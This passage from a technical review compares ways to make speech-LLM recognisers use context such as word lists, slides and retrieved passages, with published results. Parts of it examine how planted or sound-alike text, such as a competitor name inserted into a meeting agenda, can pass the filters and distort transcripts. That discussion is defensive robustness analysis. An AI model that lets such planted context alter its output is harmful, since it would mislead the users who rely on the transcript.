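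A reward can instead treat missing a listed word and wrongly inserting one alike. Kong, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning*, give a reward of 1 if a listed word occurs in both the transcript and the reference, or in neither, and 0 otherwise. They add a second reward of 1 − WER. In their earlier supervised training for context, about half of the lists lacked the correct word.

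GRPO lowered the share of target words missed from 11.99% to 8.29% on 240 difficult recordings about film and television, with two listed words for each recording, and from 15.89% to 11.24% on 240 medical recordings. Kong and colleagues also tested about 5,000 ordinary recordings, in which most of the listed words were probably irrelevant. Before GRPO, the model transcribed 77.49% of sentences without an error when it had no list and 77.36% when it had one. After GRPO, it transcribed 78.16% without an error when it had a list. A search program had chosen the listed words for their similarity to the audio, which probably makes this test harder than one with random distractors. But the paper does not report the trained model's accuracy without a list, so general improvement could again explain the gain. It also does not count false insertions.

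*PAC* (Fu, Xin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model specifically on words that sound alike. For a recording of "PAC", the word list gives "PAC" with its pronunciation, then "pack" without one, and the correct answer is "PAC". A second version of the example keeps the audio but swaps the two words in the list and in the answer, so the model is rewarded for "pack".

The audio is the same in both versions, so the model can earn the reward only by following the list. This is sensible when the two words sound identical and the list is right. However, it doesn't train the model to reject a wrong list, and might increase its reliance on one. This stage added little to the supervised training before it. The error rate on listed words fell from 6.37% to 6.19% on the harder LibriSpeech set with 2,000 distractors, and from 3.35% to 2.85% on the largest of three Mandarin test sets. Fu and colleagues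 used standard lists in these tests and did not plant words that sound like the correct ones.

Developers of commercial recognisers combine several rewards. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) averages the precision and recall of keywords, so a model loses reward for wrongly inserting keywords or missing them. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) deducts 1 from the reward when a transcript is more than twice or less than half as long as the reference. This penalises long repetitions and empty transcripts, but not one wrong name in a sentence of normal length.

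The rewards in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* come closest to a direct defence against misleading text, because one of them penalises false insertions, including names copied from the context. Another penalises invented passages in proportion to their length. The developers found hard cases by selecting recordings that their model transcribed differently from other recognisers. They also included recordings in which the speaker really does repeat something many times, since a model that learned to delete all repetitions would get these wrong. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* lists the same rewards for the newer model.

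A reward that gives extra weight to listed words could increase leakage. Researchers could check this by applying the leakage test that Züfle and Niehues ran on Phi-4-Multimodal to the supervised and GRPO versions from *RLBR*, with the wrong word on the list, and comparing the results.

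## Filtering context and limiting its influence during decoding

Besides training a recogniser to respond differently to misleading text, a developer can use a filter before decoding to discard text that seems irrelevant to the recording. During decoding, the developer can also set a number that limits how far the remaining context shifts the choice of words, much as λ did in older systems.

### Comparing the list with a rough draft

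*SLAM-LLM* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for building speech LLMs. One of its recognisers chooses words from a biasing list by comparing them with a rough transcript of the recording. The transcript comes from connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which a network assigns a letter or a blank to each short stretch of sound. Adjacent repeated letters are then merged and blanks deleted, so "bb-oo-b" becomes "bob". The CTC model receives no text context, so a misleading list cannot affect the rough transcript.

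The filter in *CTC-Assisted LLM-Based Contextual ASR* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) indexes every listed word by its pairs of neighbouring letters, so "Bob" appears under "bo" and "ob". It removes the 5,000 most common English words from the draft. For each remaining word, it looks up the listed words that share a letter pair and selects the one with the smallest edit distance, the number of letters to insert, delete or change to turn one word into the other. The speech LLM receives the selected words in its prompt as hotwords that might help.

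The table gives error rates on LibriSpeech audiobooks. The lists contained the rare words in each recording and 100 to 2,000 random distractors.

| Words in the prompt | Easier set: listed words (%) | Easier set: other words (%) | Harder set: listed words (%) | Harder set: other words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.33 | 1.11 | 20.02 | 2.49 |
| Chosen from a list of 100 | 3.67 | 1.00 | 8.02 | 2.16 |
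| Chosen from a list of 500 | 3.92 | 1.03 | 9.04 | 2.40 |
| Chosen from a list of 1,000 | 4.16 | 1.00 | 9.33 | 2.31 |
| Chosen from a list of 2,000 | 4.41 | 1.03 | 10.02 | 2.47 |
| Only the rare words spoken | 2.78 | 0.94 | 6.00 | 2.32 |

When the list grew from 100 to 2,000 words, the error rate on listed words rose from 3.67% to 4.41% on the easier set and from 8.02% to 10.02% on the harder one. Even at 2,000 words, the recogniser kept 75% of the benefit of a perfect list on the easier set and 71% on the harder one. Errors on other words stayed lower than without a list, so few wrong entries can have entered the transcripts. Some recordings contain no rare words, so their lists consisted entirely of distractors, but neither paper reports results for these recordings separately.

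The error rate depended on how the filter matched words. An earlier version ranked listed words by their closeness to any word in the draft, and kept those above a similarity threshold or the top five. With 2,000 distractors, the error rate on listed words was 5.79% on the easier set. Removing common words from the draft lowered this to 5.67%, and choosing a separate match for each remaining word lowered it to 4.41%. Yang and colleagues did not test the recogniser with an unfiltered list, so their results do not show how much the filter contributes.

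*How to Recognize New Words* provides that comparison for a different filter. For each recording and each listed word, the filter asks Qwen3-Omni whether the speaker says the word, and deletes the word if the answer is no. The table gives the error rate on listed words in recordings of company earnings calls.

| Recogniser | Spoken words only, unfiltered (%) | Spoken words only, filtered (%) | With 250 distractors, unfiltered (%) | With 250 distractors, filtered (%) |
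|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 11.28 | 12.49 | 15.69 | 11.97 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 13.12 | 15.35 | 18.44 | 14.72 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 9.39 | 10.77 | 16.38 | 12.08 |

The filter undid between 62% and 84% of the harm from 250 distractors. It made results worse when the list had no distractors, because it deleted 54 of the 867 words that people did say. It also kept 1,569 words that nobody said. If these counts refer to the longest lists, the filter rejected about 99% of the unspoken words, but they still made up nearly two thirds of what it kept because the lists contained so many of them. The unspoken words it kept are presumably those that sound most like the speech. The method is also slow, since a list of 250 words requires 250 questions about every recording.

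### Learning which words to keep

Conference talks pose a harder selection problem because their slides contain far more text than the speaker says aloud. In *Speech-Aware Long Context Pruning and Integration for Contextualized Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a speech LLM to filter this text. Their system, SAP2, uses SlideSpeech, a collection of conference videos with text extracted from the slides. When the context covers five neighbouring slides, only 0.64% of the listed words occur in the utterance.

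SAP2 works in two stages, both based on Qwen2-Audio with LoRA adapters. In the selection stage, the model receives the recording and the whole list, and is trained to output the listed words that occur in the correct transcript. In the transcription stage, a model receives the recording and only the selected words.

Both stages also shorten the context by pooling, which merges the vectors of neighbouring tokens. The system computes how strongly each audio vector attends to each context token and averages over the audio, which gives a score αᵢ for token i. For a window W of neighbouring tokens (two in the main experiments), the merged vector is

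ĥ_W = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ), with i and j running over the tokens in W.

The weighting is meant to preserve the tokens most closely related to the speech, but the formula printed in the paper's 2025 preprint makes the weights almost equal. The scores of all context tokens add up to 1, so with 400 tokens the average score is 0.0025. A token with ten times that score, merged with an average one, gets a weight of only 0.506. The pooling is therefore close to a plain average unless attention concentrates on very few tokens.

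The results also suggest that selection matters more than pooling. The table gives error rates for versions trained on 473 hours of talks and tested with the text of five slides.

| Context in the transcription prompt | All words (%) | Listed words (%) | Other words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.76 | 7.71 | 10.91 |
| Whole list | 7.94 | 6.18 | 8.14 |
| Selected words, without pooling | 7.90 | 4.35 | 8.16 |
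| Selected words, with pooling (SAP2) | 7.71 | 4.54 | 8.08 |

Selection reduced errors on listed words by 30% compared with supplying the whole list. Pooling slightly increased those errors, although it lowered the overall WER. The paper's headline improvement of 41.1% on listed words compares SAP2 with the version without context, and that baseline looks weak. Supplying the list also lowered the baseline's error rate on unlisted words by 2.8 points, although keywords should hardly affect those words. When Ma and colleagues added slide keywords to a similar recogniser for the same talks, its error rate on unlisted words barely changed, from 8.72% to 8.73%.

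Selection has to be a separate step, at least in this design. When Rong and colleagues trained a single model to write the selected words and then the transcript, its selections had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 21%, compared with 94% for SAP2. Running two stages added little time. With the text of 15 slides, SAP2 took about 6,640 seconds to process the test set, compared with 6,054 for a one-stage system that received the whole list.

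SAP2's WER was almost the same with 5 slides (7.71%) as with 15 (7.67%). This is weak evidence that SAP2 is robust to irrelevant text, because the extra slides came from the same talks and contained more of the words the speakers said.

### Retrieving passages and earlier turns

A filter can also search for whole passages. *Contextual ASR with Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues) describes an Amazon system that uses Whisper's draft transcript as a search query. The system splits background documents into 320-character passages, converts the passages and the draft into vectors that represent their meaning, and retrieves the four passages whose vectors are most similar to the draft's. Qwen-Audio-Chat then uses the audio, the draft and the passages to write a corrected transcript.

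The researchers fine-tuned the model with 20% context dropout. They also hid 40% of the draft's tokens during training so the model could not simply copy the draft. The table gives error rates on earnings calls and European Parliament speeches.

| System | Earnings calls: all words (%) | Earnings calls: rare words (%) | Parliament: all words (%) | Parliament: rare words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
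| Whisper | 10.92 | 10.95 | 9.59 | 20.94 |
| Released model, audio only | 19.11 | 22.63 | 7.43 | 26.70 |
| Released model, audio and passages | 42.48 | 28.73 | 9.28 | 22.51 |
| Fine-tuned, audio and draft | 8.99 | 9.46 | 5.65 | 17.80 |
| Fine-tuned, audio, draft and passages | 8.65 | 8.83 | 5.17 | 12.57 |

Retrieved passages more than doubled the released model's WER on earnings calls, even though they came from documents about the same call. A search program therefore cannot make up for a model that handles context badly. After fine-tuning, the passages helped, mainly with rare words in the parliamentary speeches. The fine-tuned model achieved most of its improvement over Whisper in overall WER using only the audio and draft.

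Errors in Whisper's draft transcript did little harm to the search. With 500-character passages, the retrieved text contained 44.2% of the rare words in the earnings calls when the query was Whisper's draft and 45.5% when it was the correct transcript. The full documents contained 69.0%, so even a search with the correct transcript missed about a third of the available rare words. Xiao and colleagues used real, sometimes untidy background documents, but did not test passages from the wrong document.

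*Hearing More with Less* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies retrieval to conversation history. Its method, MARS, stores the sound and a draft transcript of every utterance. For each new utterance, it retrieves the three earlier ones most similar in sound and the three most similar in meaning. It measures similarity in sound by comparing the recordings both as a whole and step by step, stretching or compressing them in time to align them.

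MARS then chooses one of the six. The two kinds of similarity have different scales, so it first normalises them. It imagines an ideal candidate with the highest value of each kind found among the six, and a worst candidate with the lowest. If d⁺ is a candidate's distance from the ideal and d⁻ its distance from the worst, its score is

c = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻),

and the highest score wins. The speech LLM receives the transcript of the winning utterance, together with the current audio and its draft. During training, MARS hides the retrieved history half the time.

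The table gives average error rates on test conversations in 11 languages.

| History in the prompt | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.89 |
| Last utterance | 9.74 |
| Last five utterances | 13.49 |
| Utterance most similar in sound | 9.41 |
| Utterance most similar in meaning | 9.23 |
| Utterance chosen by MARS | 8.96 |
| Utterance chosen by MARS, with improved drafts | 8.35 |

One well-chosen utterance did better than the most recent one, and much better than the last five. For the final row, the trained model first transcribed every utterance without history, and MARS then searched these new drafts instead of Whisper's. The paper also compares MARS with rival systems and reports that MARS's error rate on development data fell from 12.75% without context to about 9% with it. This drop overstates the effect of history, because the version without context also lacked the draft of the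 current utterance.

### Misleading text that passes a filter

In the earlier invented example, a team is about to order from Halden Freight, and a competitor called Holden Freight has planted its own name in the agenda. A search by meaning would rank the planted sentences highly because they are about ordering freight. It would discard unrelated items, which do little harm, and keep the planted sentences, which can change the order. For the same reason, it would also keep the on-topic sentences that Züfle and Niehues used to test leakage.

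A search by sound would also keep "Holden", which differs from "Halden" by one vowel. *NIM4-ASR* reduces this risk by accepting a hotword only if its phonemes exactly match part of the phoneme draft. The paper reports that missing a hotword often does less harm than retrieving a wrong one, because the language model may still produce the right name without a hotword. However, exact matching cannot separate names that sound identical, and one wrong phoneme in the draft is enough to exclude the right name.

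The draft may contain the error that the filter should prevent. Suppose the CTC draft in the invented meeting has "Holden" instead of "Halden", and both names are on the list. The filter from *SLAM-LLM* passes only one listed word for each word in the draft, so it keeps "Holden", which matches exactly, and deletes "Halden". In one respect this is worse than no filtering, because the speech LLM could have chosen between the names by sound if both were in the prompt.

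The filter can also pass a wrong name when the draft is correct. If the draft has "Halden" but the list contains only "Holden", the filter passes "Holden", because its final version has no minimum similarity. A filter that deletes common words from the draft can also miss names. In an example from *LOGIC* (Wang, Xue and Li, 2026), a recogniser wrote "If I" for "Yvonne". The filter would delete both words and have nothing left to compare with "Yvonne".

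MARS has a similar weakness. It scores the candidates only against each other, so it always supplies an earlier utterance, even when none is relevant. Searching by sound can also retrieve an earlier transcription error. If the recogniser wrote "Dr Toll" the first time the patient said "Dr Thole", that utterance may be the closest match when the patient repeats the name, and its transcript contains the wrong name.

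Published tests provide little evidence about these cases. The distractors for the list filters were random words or text from the same talk, and the retrieval systems searched real documents and conversations. A stricter test would replace the spoken name in the context with a sound-alike, then count how often the sound-alike passes the filter and how often it then reaches the transcript.

### Mixing two runs of the model

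Text that passes a filter can still do less damage if the developer limits its weight. Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Decoding Method for Controllable Contextual Speech Recognition Based on Speech LLM*, run the same recogniser twice in parallel, with and without the context. At each step, let p_c(y) be the probability of token y with the context and p₀(y) its probability without. The system uses the mixture

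p(y) = w p_c(y) + (1 − w) p₀(y).

The paper writes the weight w as α/(1 + α). After each step, both runs continue from the same chosen token.

In an invented example, a recogniser must choose between "Texas" and "Nexus", and its text context favours "Nexus". For simplicity, each word is a single token and no other word is possible. The table gives the probability of "Nexus".

| What the speaker says | Without context | With context | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
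|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas", clearly | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| "Nexus", indistinctly | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

With a weight of 0.7, the recogniser writes "Nexus" in both cases, so the context causes an error in one of them. With a weight of 0.3, it writes "Texas" in both and misses the correction that the context would have provided in the other. Only a weight between about 0.43 and 0.67 gives the right word in both cases, and the developer has to choose the weight without knowing which case will come up.

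When w is below one half, the mixture guarantees that planted text cannot displace a token that is probable enough without context. At w = 0.3, the token's probability without context must be above 0.714, because 0.7 × 0.714 is one half. At w = 0.7, the reverse holds, and a token with a probability above 0.714 with context wins regardless of the probabilities without context.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on AISHELL-1, a collection of read Mandarin speech, with a list of 400 names and other terms. They had trained one model on lists that contained only the spoken terms, and another on lists with 5 to 50 extra terms. The table gives the character error rate, and the precision and recall for rare terms.

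| Weight on context | Clean lists in training: error rate (%) | Precision / recall (%) | Extra terms in training: error rate (%) | Precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 100 / 23 | 3.28 | 99 / 23 |
| 0.3 | 3.36 | 84 / 47 | 3.20 | 99 / 43 |
| 0.7 | 3.26 | 98 / 33 | 2.88 | 98 / 64 |
| 1 | 6.35 | 17 / 52 | 2.93 | 90 / 74 |

At full weight, the long list almost doubled the error rate of the model trained on clean lists, and only 17% of the rare terms it wrote were correct. Mixing brought the error rate slightly below its level without a list. But the model trained with extra terms did better at full weight than the other model did at any weight, so a developer who can retrain the recogniser has more to gain from training with extra terms than from mixing. For the model trained with extra terms, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.7 reduced the error rate by only 0.05 points but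 lowered recall of rare terms from 74% to 64%.

The paper gives 0.7 as the best weight for both models. But for the model trained on clean lists, recall is higher and precision is lower at 0.3 than at 0.7, although a larger weight on context should raise recall and lower precision. The same happens with a shorter list of 233 rare terms. The paper's table may have the rows for 0.3 and 0.7 swapped, in which case the best weight for that model would be 0.3.

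A negative weight suppresses the listed terms. At a weight of −1, recall of rare terms fell from 23% to 1%, while the character error rate rose from 3.28% to 4.75%. A company could use a negative weight to keep confidential names out of transcripts, but the transcripts would also omit those names when someone actually said them.

The main drawback is the added computing time. The language model has to calculate two sets of probabilities for every token, which roughly doubles the computation, although the system could encode the audio once for both runs. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the added computation but do not measure it.

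### Adding a bonus to listed names

*LOGIC* describes a cheaper method, developed at Microsoft, that does not put the list in the prompt at all. It changes the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Let z(k) be the logit of token k, and let Π be the number of tokens of a listed name that the transcript has matched so far. If token k would change that number to Π′(k), the new logit is

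z′(k) = z(k) + λ[Π′(k) − Π],

as long as the match does not get shorter. A token that begins or continues a listed name gains a bonus of λ, and a token that does neither keeps its score.

Adding λ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^λ, which is about 1.5 for λ = 0.4 and 2.7 for λ = 1. In the example above, the odds of "Nexus" without context were 1 to 9 when the speaker said "Texas", and 1 to 4 when the speaker said "Nexus" indistinctly. A bonus of 1 changes neither result. A bonus above 1.39 corrects the indistinct "Nexus", and one above 2.20 also wrongly turns "Texas" into "Nexus". A name of several tokens receives the bonus several times, so the same λ favours long names more.

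A partial match can also mislead the recogniser, for example if it starts to write "Alexander" when the speaker says "algorithm". A token that breaks off a match therefore incurs a penalty of λΠ, to offset the bonus already added. But the penalty also makes it harder to abandon a wrong name. With λ = 1 and one token matched, continuing adds 1 to the logit and breaking off subtracts 1, which multiplies the odds of continuing by 7.4, compared with 2.7 without the penalty. Wang and colleagues tested the bonus and the penalty only together, so it is unclear whether the penalty helps.

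They applied the method to Phi-4-mini, using recordings that contain people's names in nine languages and 11 regional varieties. With λ at 0.4, the error rate on names fell by an average of 9% relative to the model without a list. In American English, for example, it fell from 22.36% to 19.83%. False insertions of names rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points, with the largest rise, 0.94 points, in Mandarin. The overall WER changed by no more than 0.1 points. With λ at 1, the error rate on names fell by an average of 17%, but the paper does not report false insertions at that setting, where they are most likely.

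The method runs the model only once, and a list of 2,210 names increased processing time by 2.8%. It saves time by computing bonuses only for tokens that occur in a listed name, typically 100 to 1,000 out of more than 150,000. When the list was also in the prompt, adding the bonus reduced errors on names by a further 5%. However, λ then limits only the bonus, so the prompt can still mislead the model as before.

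*Contextual Earnings-22* found that prompting with listed terms and boosting them in this way both substantially improved their recognition, but systems still differed greatly in their resistance to distractors. Wang and colleagues did not test lists that contained a sound-alike in place of the spoken name. A sound-alike would earn the same bonus as the right name, since the bonus depends on the spelling in the list, not the sound.
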